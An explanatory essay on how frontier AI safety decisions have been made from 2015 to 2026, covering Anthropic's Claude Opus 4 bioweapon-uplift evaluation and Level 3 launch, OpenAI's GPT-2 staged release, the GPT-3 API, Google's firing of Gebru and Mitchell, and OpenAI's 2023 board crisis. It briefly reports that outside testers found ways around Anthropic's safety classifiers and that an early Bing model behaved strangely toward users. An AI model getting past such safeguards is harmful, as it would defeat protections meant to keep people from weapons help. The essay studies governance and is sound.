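# Who makes the safety decisions about frontier AI, 2015–2026

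## Which decisions are at issue, and what would show that they have moved

Frontier AI models are general-purpose AI systems about as capable as the best that exist at the time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build them, and before each launch somebody has to decide whether the model is safe enough to release. The companies mainly test whether a model could cause severe harm, for example by helping an amateur make a biological weapon or by finding and exploiting flaws in software. If the results look alarming, a company can add protections, limit who gets access, delay the launch or abandon it.

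Many observers now think that safety decisions about frontier AI have passed from technical researchers to executives, boards, investors, regulators and national governments. The claim is hard to test as it stands, because a single release involves several decisions, and different people can make each one.

### One release, from test result to launch

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is a written policy that links levels of risk to required protections and names who decides. The protections come in numbered levels, and every earlier Anthropic model had launched under Level 2. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model needs Level 3 protections if it can "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological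 or nuclear weapons.

That condition is a risk threshold, but Anthropic had to define "significantly" in numbers before anyone could test against it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the technical document that accompanied the launch, describes one of the tests. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only basic internet resources, while other participants also had the model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic had decided in advance that risk would stay at acceptable levels if the model multiplied scores by 2.8 or less, and that a factor of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk.

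The control group averaged 25% and the people with Opus 4 averaged 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. (Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released alongside it, had an uplift of 1.70.) Every participant also made critical errors. The result was therefore on the acceptable side of the lower line, but Anthropic concluded that it was too close to rule out the danger. There was some reason for that caution, because each average had a margin of 13 percentage points either way. At the extremes of those margins, the uplift could have been anything from about 1.3 to about 6.3, a range that includes both lines.

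Other tests gave conflicting results, which somebody had to weigh. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as reassuring and one above 80% as a sign that the model had reached the threshold. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. It beat human experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well below the 27 that would have caused concern. After three days of probing the model, Deloitte's specialists reported substantially increased risk in some parts of the route to a weapon.

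Under a set procedure, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which runs the dangerous-capability tests, wrote a report, and a separate internal team reviewed and criticized it. Both documents went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, and to the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Those two made the final decision, which was to launch Opus 4 under Level 3. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with the power to appoint directors, received the compiled test scores. Anthropic explained in its announcement that, under the policy, the stricter level also applies when the company has not established that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, that the company did not know the model was risky but felt "it's close enough that we can't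 rule it out."

Anthropic then had to decide whether the safeguards were good enough. The main one was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check requests and answers and block those that would help with biological weapons. Outside testers found a small number of ways around them, which Anthropic fixed. The company said it was satisfied that the defenses met its own standard, but wrote that this first version would "almost certainly not be perfect." Launching a model means accepting the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Anthropic judged that a hostile state could still steal the model. Kaplan also told Perrigo that some bioweapons might kill people without causing a pandemic, and that the company was not trying to block every misuse of that kind.

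A model can still turn out to be dangerous after it is approved and in use, so Anthropic planned to monitor traffic, pay people who reported new ways around the classifiers, and repair weaknesses within days or weeks. It also kept the option of lowering the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 had never needed them.

### Findings and judgments

A release like this one has six parts: setting the threshold, running the evaluation, judging the safeguards, accepting the residual risk, approving the launch, and stopping the model later if necessary. Only the evaluation is a purely technical finding. Another team could repeat the trial and show that 63% was wrong. Judging the safeguards is partly technical, because an engineer can measure how often a classifier fails, but someone still has to decide what failure rate is acceptable. The other four parts are judgments about acceptable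 harm. Evidence is relevant to them, but people who know all of it can still disagree.

Other industries make such judgments more openly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is "unacceptable" and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable." Those limits are also value judgments, but they are stated in terms of deaths, and anyone can read them and object. AI developers mostly set capability thresholds instead, which use what a model can do as a stand-in for the harm it might cause. Anthropic acknowledged that it was unsure how a 2.53-fold improvement in a written plan translates into a probability of death. The estimate of added risk also depends on the comparison. Anthropic measured Opus 4 against what people could do with the tools of 2023, and the added risk might have looked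 smaller against the AI models already on the market in 2025.

Companies differ openly on how much harm to accept. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of the technology and the freedom to use it. Altman was explaining how OpenAI's approach to strict guardrails differs from Anthropic's. The two companies could agree on every test result and still make different decisions about which models to release.

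### Who takes part, and what kind of power they have

Safety researchers design the tests and build many of the safeguards, usually as employees of the company whose model they are testing. Chief executives tend to make the final decision inside a company. A board of directors can dismiss the chief executive, and some boards have a safety committee. The safety committee at the nonprofit that controls OpenAI can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own thresholds, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Investors provide the money and can apply pressure by voting or threatening to leave.

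Outside the company, external evaluators such as Deloitte test models or check a developer's safety claims. Regulators write and enforce legal duties, though these can be narrow. California and New York require frontier developers to disclose information, but Just Security points out that neither state's law lets a regulator halt a deployment. National security agencies bring secret knowledge that companies lack. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has examined Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since February 2024, and it gives the company only high-level metrics and guidance. Governments and evaluators may both get a model before the public does, but for different reasons. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, treats the evaluator's access as a means of assurance and the government's as a state's claim to see a model before anyone else.

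Formal authority is the right to decide under a contract, a charter, a company policy or a law. Effective power is the ability to get one's way in practice, with or without that right. OpenAI's board had the formal authority to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and used it, but four days later he was set to return and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Effective power can also exist without clear formal authority. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* argues that the US executive branch can impose heavy sanctions on an AI company even though no specific statute sets the terms and officials don't have to publish their reasons.

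Researchers can influence a decision without holding either kind of power. Suppose a company's published policy forbids it to release any model that breaks into a simulated bank network in more than 10% of attempts, and only the chief executive can approve a launch. Researchers run the test 100 times, and the model gets in 74 times. The chief executive wanted to launch, but she calls it off because the result is too far over the limit to dispute and ignoring a public rule would hurt the company more than a delay. The researchers' influence comes from their evidence, and it is fragile. If the model had broken in only 11 times, she could have asked for another run or questioned whether the simulation was much like a real bank. And if she is free to rewrite the policy, she can raise the limit to 80% and launch the model despite the 74 break-ins.

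### Five questions

The same questions can be put to any release or dispute. Opus 4 shows what the answers look like.

1. Who set the rule? Anthropic did, and it could change the rule. On May 14, 2025, eight days before the launch, Anthropic amended a footnote so that its Level 3 security standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. The earlier wording had left out only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The company described the revision as minor.
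2. Who held the evidence? Mostly Anthropic, which kept some biological results and thresholds from the public as too sensitive but showed its complete assessment to its outside testing partners.
3. Who could approve? The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive chose the level of protection. No government body had to agree.
4. Who could stop it? In practice, the company. As Perrigo noted at the time, Anthropic was the judge of its own compliance, and breaking the policy carried no external penalty beyond possible damage to its reputation.
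5. Who prevailed when people disagreed? Anthropic's account of the process describes no disagreement between its testers and its executives, so the case gives no answer.

The last question is the most informative and the hardest to answer. When researchers recommend caution and executives choose it, an outsider cannot tell whether the executives deferred to the researchers or would have done the same anyway. Only a disagreement between the two groups can show which is true, and the people involved in such disagreements tend to give different accounts of them.

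### The claim and its rivals

The strongest form of the claim is that in the early years a small group of researchers understood what the models could do and, in effect, decided what was safe to publish. By 2026, on this view, researchers supply test results to the people who decide. Executives approve launches, boards and shareholders can replace executives, and a government can overrule all of them.

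The most striking evidence is recent. On June 12, 2026, the US government issued an export control directive, which legally restricts the supply of technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. According to the think tank Third Way, the directive effectively suspended access to Anthropic's model Fable 5. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staff member, called the government's nominally voluntary testing program a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime." By July, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, the heads of the leading companies agreed that the federal government should regulate them and disagreed mainly about who should hold the authority.

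Safety decisions have shifted away from researchers only if researchers could once approve or stop a release, or at least usually got their way, and have since lost that power. A powerful government in 2026 does not show what researchers could do earlier. The same events can be read in at least three other ways, and each could be right about some parts of a safety decision and wrong about others.

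Executives may have made these decisions all along, and the only change may be that companies now publish their procedures. Before he founded Anthropic, Amodei led the work on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. By his account in The Decoder, OpenAI's top leaders still made the key decisions about governance, safety studies and release. If he did not control the model's release, the researchers under him probably didn't either. Amodei left because he had lost trust in OpenAI's leadership, and he now runs a competitor, so records from the time deserve more weight than his recollection. Early cases in which a company launched a model despite researchers' objections would support the view that executives always decided. A case in which researchers' objections kept a model unreleased against executives' wishes would be strong evidence against it.

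Power may instead have gathered among executives without ever reaching public bodies. Amodei has lent this view some support. When an interviewer asked who had elected him and Altman, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025), and three months later he told another interviewer that the concentration of power had come about "almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026). Whitehead, in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future*, expects stock market listings to entrench it, because special classes of shares let founders keep voting control while owning a minority of the company. Anthropic withheld an earlier model, Mythos, because of its hacking abilities, and Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that even this cautious decision showed how far the public relies on the discretion of a few executives.

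The directive of June 2026 fits this second picture badly, because an executive branch plainly overrode a company. It fits Austin's version better. Austin describes a handful of executives and officials settling matters in private meetings, without a legislative choice or public vote. In that version, power has reached some officials but not the public institutions that could hold them to account.

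It is also possible that researchers have lost less influence than it seems, because everyone else depends on their tests. Hatheway writes that most of the researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies building them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Hyperdimensional says its writer knew nobody in the Trump administration with experience of frontier AI. According to Third Way, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, has a budget of $15 million and relies on companies to submit their models voluntarily. A director or an official who wants to know what a model can do has to ask the researchers who tested it, or others with similar expertise.

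That dependence gives researchers influence only as long as their results are clear, and the results are getting harder to interpret. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research now took assessments "more subjective than we would like." In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, placed the model below the threshold for help with novel biological and chemical weapons but called this a "much less clear" judgment than before. In one exercise, two of three teams of general biologists using Mythos 5 had outperformed all three teams that included specialists. Unclear results leave more to the discretion of whoever judges them, but they could also make expert interpreters more valuable, so researchers' influence could rise or fall.

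Officials also don't need test results for every decision. They can refuse a model without understanding it, though they would have to understand it to approve it responsibly. Hyperdimensional predicted that the government would answer every request for a general release with "no" until it had some safety standard to apply.

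## 2015 to 2022: how labs decided before there were written rules

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of the policy it later applied to Opus 4. Before that, no leading AI company had a public safety framework, and companies decided on releases case by case. If researchers ever held the authority they are said to have lost, they held it in these years. Most of the surviving evidence from this period concerns OpenAI.

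### OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Fortune (2026) compared the mission statements in OpenAI's annual filings and found that in 2016 the lab wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way." In its 2018 Charter, however, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce what it published. It also said that its primary duty was to humanity. OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful, well-intentioned rival, and to help it, if the rival came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work). A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years.

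Nearly every commitment in OpenAI's Charter has "we" as its subject. The Charter did not specify who would estimate a rival's chances or decide that a model was too risky to publish. It gave no one a veto, including researchers. Formal authority therefore stayed with the nonprofit's board and the executives who answered to it.

### GPT-2, February to November 2019

The first real test came within a year, when OpenAI had to decide how to release GPT-2, a language model it had trained to predict the next word on text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. AI researchers normally put such models online for anyone to download. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced it would publish only a small version, because people might use the full one to produce fake news, impersonate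 others or automate spam. It called the decision an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. In May it settled on a "staged release," in which larger versions would follow as people learned more about the smaller ones.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI said at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Researchers could experiment with this version while the rest stayed private |
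| May | 355 million | Misuse risk was substantially lower than for the full model, and many others could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | Early findings called for more caution, but the full model would probably follow within months |
| November | 1.5 billion | The full model was only slightly more convincing than the last one, and no strong evidence of misuse had appeared |

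(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

The best account of how OpenAI reached the decision is Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, some of them anonymous OpenAI staff. A senior employee told him that almost all release decisions at OpenAI came from many people there trying out a new model. No test had a set passing score. Employees generated samples, posted them on the company's messaging system and argued about whether they had built "deep fakes for text." Some told the senior employee not to release the model before the US midterm elections of November 2018. Over the winter, the senior employee generated fake stories about Brexit and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and the results alarmed his colleagues further.

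OpenAI held the model back partly for fear of misuse. Two employees told Shevlane that the decision was also symbolic. They expected much more dangerous models within a few years and wanted AI researchers to get used to caution before it mattered. OpenAI's staff were also in a hurry to frame the issue before Google did. In January 2019 Google researchers had described a related system and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting uses.

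Seven people signed the announcement, including the policy specialists Jack Clark and Miles Brundage, the research leaders Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, and Alec Radford, who had led the technical work. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, and Tasha McCauley, a board member, commented on drafts. This is the strongest evidence from the period that researchers made the decisions, because the people who understood the model designed the policy with those who studied its effects on society. But several of the signers were also senior managers, and OpenAI did not say who gave final approval. There is also no sign that an executive wanted a full release in February and lost the argument.

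### What the monitoring found, and who really set the pace

OpenAI gave four universities and research institutes access to the unreleased model. In a Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the New York Times. In August OpenAI wrote that findings like this made it more cautious about releasing language models. By November, Cornell had measured credibility scores of 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI said the small size of the last increase made it more inclined to release the full model. Both readings are reasonable, but OpenAI had never said what score would stop a release, so it could have defended either decision with the same data.

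Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector identified about 95% of the full model's text, but the company thought a detector might need at least 99.9% accuracy to be usable. OpenAI also found no strong evidence of misuse, but this was the weakest of the findings because the company could not see what people did with downloaded copies and had to search the internet for signs of misuse.

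OpenAI also chose who got to study the model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral "staged release board" make that choice, partly so that auditors would not fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

Meanwhile, other researchers were building their own versions of GPT-2. Shevlane estimated that the computing cost $25,000 to $50,000, and a Google cloud program gave some of them free computing. A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a similar model designed to write fake news, in under two months. The team did not publish the largest version but gave it to researchers who asked by email, after a quick web search of their names. In August, two graduate students at Brown University put a full-size equivalent of GPT-2 online. Salesforce released a slightly larger model in September.

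Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced in June that he had reproduced GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone talked him out of it. Persuasion was the only way anyone could stop him. Clark called him and explained the risks of disinformation, but Leahy still leaned towards publishing. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, argued that GPT-2 itself was probably harmless but that punishing a lab for taking its time would set a bad precedent. Leahy agreed at once and kept his model private (it later proved much weaker than he had thought).

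In November OpenAI said it was completing its original plan. In later comments to the US government on openly available models, it said the lack of significant misuse had given it the confidence to release. The senior employee admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had also contributed. By then, refusing to release would have achieved little, since anyone could download an equivalent. Shevlane estimates that the whole effort delayed a malicious user by about four to seven months.

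According to CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, policy specialists largely welcomed OpenAI's experiment in withholding GPT-2, but many machine-learning researchers opposed it as a bid for publicity that made results harder to check. Hugh Zhang of Stanford argued, in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, that secrecy suits technologies that destroy, such as nuclear weapons, but is the wrong response to those that deceive. He said Photoshop did little lasting damage because everybody knows that photographs can be faked, and he expected people to learn the same suspicion of text. He allowed that a short delay might help if OpenAI committed to a release date. EFF, a digital rights group, objected that OpenAI had published a bulleted list of general risks and nothing like a rigorous assessment. EFF's criticism has held up well, but Zhang's depended on GPT-2 being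 weak, and his argument about deception would not cover a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

Researchers were therefore on both sides of the GPT-2 dispute. OpenAI's own researchers helped write the rule, held most of the evidence and got the delay they wanted, but outside researchers, who had no say in the rule, defeated it.

### GPT-3 and the move to a controlled service

A month after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money but capped their profits. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and took over 100 times as much computing to train as GPT-2.

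OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers instead of releasing copies of it. It sold access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive an answer. VentureBeat quoted the company's explanation that this felt "inherently safer," because OpenAI could cut off access if an application turned out to be harmful. The first reason OpenAI listed, however, was that selling the technology would help pay for its research.

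Both reasons were probably sincere, but the API's origins were less planned than either suggests. Shevlane's senior source said it began around January 2020 as an internal tool, because OpenAI learned more about its models when more employees could play with them. Colleagues then noticed that it might make a product, which would please Microsoft. The researchers were trying to avoid attention. They delayed the GPT-3 paper by some months, wrote it to be "really big" and "dull," and published it in May 2020 without a blog post. OpenAI opened the API to customers in June, and by late July early users' demonstrations had made GPT-3 one of the most talked-about AI systems in the world. Nobody appears to have overruled the researchers, but the company now also wanted to sell a product, and that required publicity.

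OpenAI made four irreversible decisions about GPT-2, but it had to keep making decisions about GPT-3. Developers had to submit applications for approval before launching them, and staff from the policy and safety teams met regularly to discuss hard cases. They could demand changes, such as requiring users to log in. The rules barred uses that OpenAI had hardly discussed for GPT-2, including medical diagnosis and the classification of people by protected characteristics. In April 2021 OpenAI's monitoring found players of a text adventure called AI Dungeon generating sexual stories about children, and the company had the game's makers add a filter. OpenAI could not detect other misuse from its servers. A Berkeley student spent two weeks posting GPT-3's self-help articles as his own, and OpenAI never intervened, even though one reached the top of the forum Hacker News. After two years, OpenAI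 reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most.

This gave safety staff more influence over daily use than anyone had had with GPT-2. They could refuse an application or tighten a rule, and developers could not get around the decision with a free equivalent of GPT-3, because nobody had put one online by February 2022. Such control lasts only while the model's files stay private. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that when Stability AI tried something similar with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, the files leaked within 12 days. Each refusal may also lose the lab a paying customer.

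Safety staff do not seem to have controlled the largest decisions. In September 2020 Microsoft (2020) announced an exclusive license to GPT-3, which let it build the technology into its own products. OpenAI said existing API customers would notice no difference, but InfoQ (2020) noted that the two companies had not disclosed the terms. Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI's usage rules bound Microsoft, or whether anyone responsible for safety had to agree to the deal. Amodei later recalled that OpenAI's top leaders made the key decisions about GPT-3, which is consistent with what little is known.

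### Gebru, Mitchell and Google

In the same year, researchers and managers at Google clashed openly over a paper about the risks of large language models. The conflict shows who controlled evidence about risks rather than who controlled a launch. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and other colleagues. The paper argued that ever larger models harmed the environment and absorbed prejudices from text that nobody could fully inspect. Google was using such models in its search engine.

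In November 2020 managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees. She asked who had objected and why, and said she would arrange a date to leave if the company would not meet her conditions. On December 2 Google told her that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, citing an email in which she had criticized the company to colleagues. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

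Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, wrote that the authors had submitted the paper a day before an external deadline, when reviewers needed two weeks, and that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru's supporters replied that Google did not normally enforce the two-week rule. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive information and never for the quality of the literature review. Reuters reported later that month that Google had introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics" and had asked some authors not to cast its technology in a negative light.

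Google fired Mitchell on February 19, 2021. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Axios had reported that she was using automated scripts to search her messages for evidence that Google had mistreated Gebru. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and to speak up about Gebru's firing.

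The two sides disagree about motives and about whether Gebru resigned, but they agree that managers decided whether the researchers' evidence could appear under Google's name. Both leaders of the team lost their jobs within three months. The paper still came out in March 2021, with Mitchell listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell."

### The founders of Anthropic leave OpenAI

OpenAI's internal disagreement ended when a group of its safety researchers and other staff left in late 2020. In 2021 they founded Anthropic. The founders included three of the seven people who had signed the GPT-2 announcement: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and Jack Clark. They did not criticize OpenAI publicly at the time. According to Shevlane, many onlookers inferred that commercial pressure had driven them out, and pointed to the GPT-3 API.

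Amodei's loss of trust in OpenAI's leaders is on record, but it isn't clear which decision, if any, Anthropic's founders had tried and failed to change. Their departure suggests that senior researchers could not get their way on something they cared about, even though one of them ran OpenAI's research. As executives of Anthropic, they could make such decisions themselves. The company trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in spring 2022 and says it chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public.

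### ChatGPT

OpenAI made the opposite choice that autumn. It had finished training GPT-4 and planned to release it in early 2023. According to the New York Times, an executive told employees in mid-November 2022 to release a chatbot within two weeks, using an older model. The instruction confused some staff. Some of OpenAI's leaders worried that a rival would release a chatbot first, and they also wanted public feedback before launching GPT-4.

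OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a "research preview." The researchers who built it knew about the launch, as did friends and family who had tried early versions. The Atlantic later reported that many employees outside the project, some of them in safety roles, did not realize it had launched. Helen Toner, then a director, has said that the board learned of it from Twitter.

There were reasons to treat ChatGPT's launch as minor. Developers had been able to use closely related models through the API for months, and OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse many harmful requests. Its researchers have described the chatbot as a modest step from existing technology, and none is known to have tried to stop the launch. Executives set the timetable, but it is unknown whether they would have yielded to a serious objection. They also badly underestimated demand. The highest guess in an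 office pool on first-week users was 100,000, but ChatGPT reached a million in five days.

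## 2023 and 2024: OpenAI's board removes its chief executive, and safety researchers leave

OpenAI's board may have had no say in the launch of ChatGPT, but it had the power to dismiss the chief executive. On November 17, 2023, it dismissed Sam Altman, and four days later it agreed to take him back. Many of the company's safety researchers left over the following year.

### A board that answered to no shareholder

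OpenAI set up a for-profit company in March 2019 and put its nonprofit's board in control. Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, who must look after shareholders' interests, but OpenAI's investors did not choose the board, and the company's main legal duty was to the aims of the Charter. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake" (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

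In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars, had no board seat and did not control OpenAI. His statement accurately described Microsoft's formal authority.

By November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked for OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were outsiders who held no shares in the company: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of the think tank CSET. The outsiders needed a fourth vote to remove Altman, and Sutskever, one of the most respected researchers in the field, provided it.

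### Five days in November

On Friday, November 17, the four directors announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered their work. Their statement (OpenAI, 2023) gave no examples. It named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company. He resigned the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reports that three others also resigned that day, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, and Aleksander Madry, who ran the team that tested new models for catastrophic risks.

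Executives and investors spent the weekend trying to bring Altman back. The directors refused, and late on Sunday they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department. On Monday, OpenAI's employees circulated a letter in which they threatened to follow the two men to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated them and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed it.

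Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to quit believable. Employees who make such a threat normally risk unemployment, but these employees wrote in their letter that Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. In a message to staff after his return, Altman thanked Microsoft's leaders, who "were ready to welcome all of us." If the employees had left, Microsoft could have continued much of the work itself, because it supplied OpenAI's computers and had a license to its technology, and the directors would have controlled a company with hardly any staff.

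Many employees also had a financial reason to sign. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the deal in doubt. Under the 2019 agreements, employees had accepted that the mission came before their financial stake, so their possible loss should not have influenced the board. But the agreements could not require them to keep working for a board that acted on that principle.

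The two sides argued about whether the board could lawfully let the company fail. The employees complained in their letter that the directors had told executives that destroying OpenAI "would be consistent with the mission." Toner later told the Wall Street Journal that a company lawyer had warned the directors they would breach their duties if OpenAI fell apart. Fortune (2023) reported that she called this pressure an "intimidation tactic." Toner's argument was stronger, given what OpenAI had told its investors in 2019, but she still lost her board seat.

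On the night of November 21, the two sides agreed on Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back immediately. The new board commissioned an outside review, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board.

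### Why the researchers sided with Altman

Most of OpenAI's researchers supported Altman against the board. Pachocki and Madry returned with him. Sutskever signed the employees' letter and wrote that he "deeply regretted" his part in the dismissal. Jan Leike, who led a team working on the control of future AI systems, publicly called on the directors to resign, and six months later he left OpenAI over safety concerns.

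Toner offered several explanations in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said employees had heard that the only alternatives were Altman's immediate return and the destruction of the company. She added that some expected to make a lot of money from the share sale, some loved their colleagues and their work, and some feared retaliation if they opposed Altman. A simpler explanation is that the directors had removed a popular leader without giving anyone a convincing reason. An employee who cared a great deal about safety could reasonably have thought that an unexplained dismissal was making OpenAI less safe, particularly if most of its staff were about to move to Microsoft, where no nonprofit board would have authority over them.

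The directors may have lost because the board never had the power its documents described, since it depended on employees who could leave and on an investor that could hire them. They may also have lost because they used their power badly, and the two explanations are hard to separate. The outside reviewers criticized the directors for acting in haste, without giving important people advance notice or Altman a chance to respond. Toner says they had to work in secret because Altman would have done everything he could to undermine them if he had known. Better preparation might have persuaded more of the staff, but it would not have changed the share sale or Microsoft's interest in keeping the team together. If the board could dismiss the chief executive only with his employees' consent, it had much less authority than it did on paper.

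### Competing accounts of the dismissal

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the directors had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust between him and them, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. It concluded that the directors' statement of November 17 had accurately described their reasons and that they had acted within their "broad discretion." It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." Altman rejoined the board.

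Toner gave her fullest account two months later. According to Fortune (2024), she said Altman had obstructed the board for years by withholding information, misrepresenting events and "in some cases outright lying." In addition to her complaint about the launch of ChatGPT, she said he had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund and had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. She also said he had tried to force her off the board over a research paper she had co-written, which compared OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT unfavorably with Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude.

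Altman said he strongly disagreed with Toner's recollection of events. In March 2024, he had already apologized for one part of his conduct. He wrote that he had believed a former director, whom he did not name, was harming OpenAI, and that he should have handled the matter "with more grace and care."

Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist in May 2024 that companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves under pressure to make a profit, and that governments should regulate them. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that WilmerHale had rejected the idea that any safety concern "necessitated Mr. Altman's replacement," according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*.

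These accounts conflict less than they appear to. WilmerHale's finding is strong evidence against a story that spread in November 2023, that the directors had acted to stop a dangerous breakthrough. But Toner's main complaint was that the board could not oversee the company. Directors who depend on the chief executive for information about safety cannot oversee safety once they stop believing him, even when no particular model is in dispute. The review is also limited as evidence, because Taylor and Summers, who supervised it, had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, and outsiders have only the summary.

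More testimony came in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a charity to a business went to trial. Sutskever said he had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Murati testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth. Her testimony supports Toner's description of him and is hard to dismiss, because she had worked for his return. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never ruled on the merits of his claims (Fortune, 2026).

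### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

One of these procedures was the Deployment Safety Board, a joint committee of OpenAI and Microsoft. In a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, Microsoft wrote that the two companies had set up the process in 2021. They had agreed on capability thresholds, and any model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or its use in a product. Microsoft listed GPT-4 among the models that had gone through the process.

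In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said in a New York Times article republished by the NZ Herald that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft did not have the safety board's approval, and that the board learned of the test from reports of Bing behaving strangely towards users. He said the board then did nothing to stop Microsoft from launching the product more widely.

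Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him, and a Microsoft spokesman denied it, saying the tests in India had not used any OpenAI model. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed to the denial and noted that this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the Times article. But Microsoft later reversed its denial. In August two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan (2024), cited the Times in a letter to Altman and referred to Microsoft's "admission" that it had used an early version of GPT-4 in India before safety approval.

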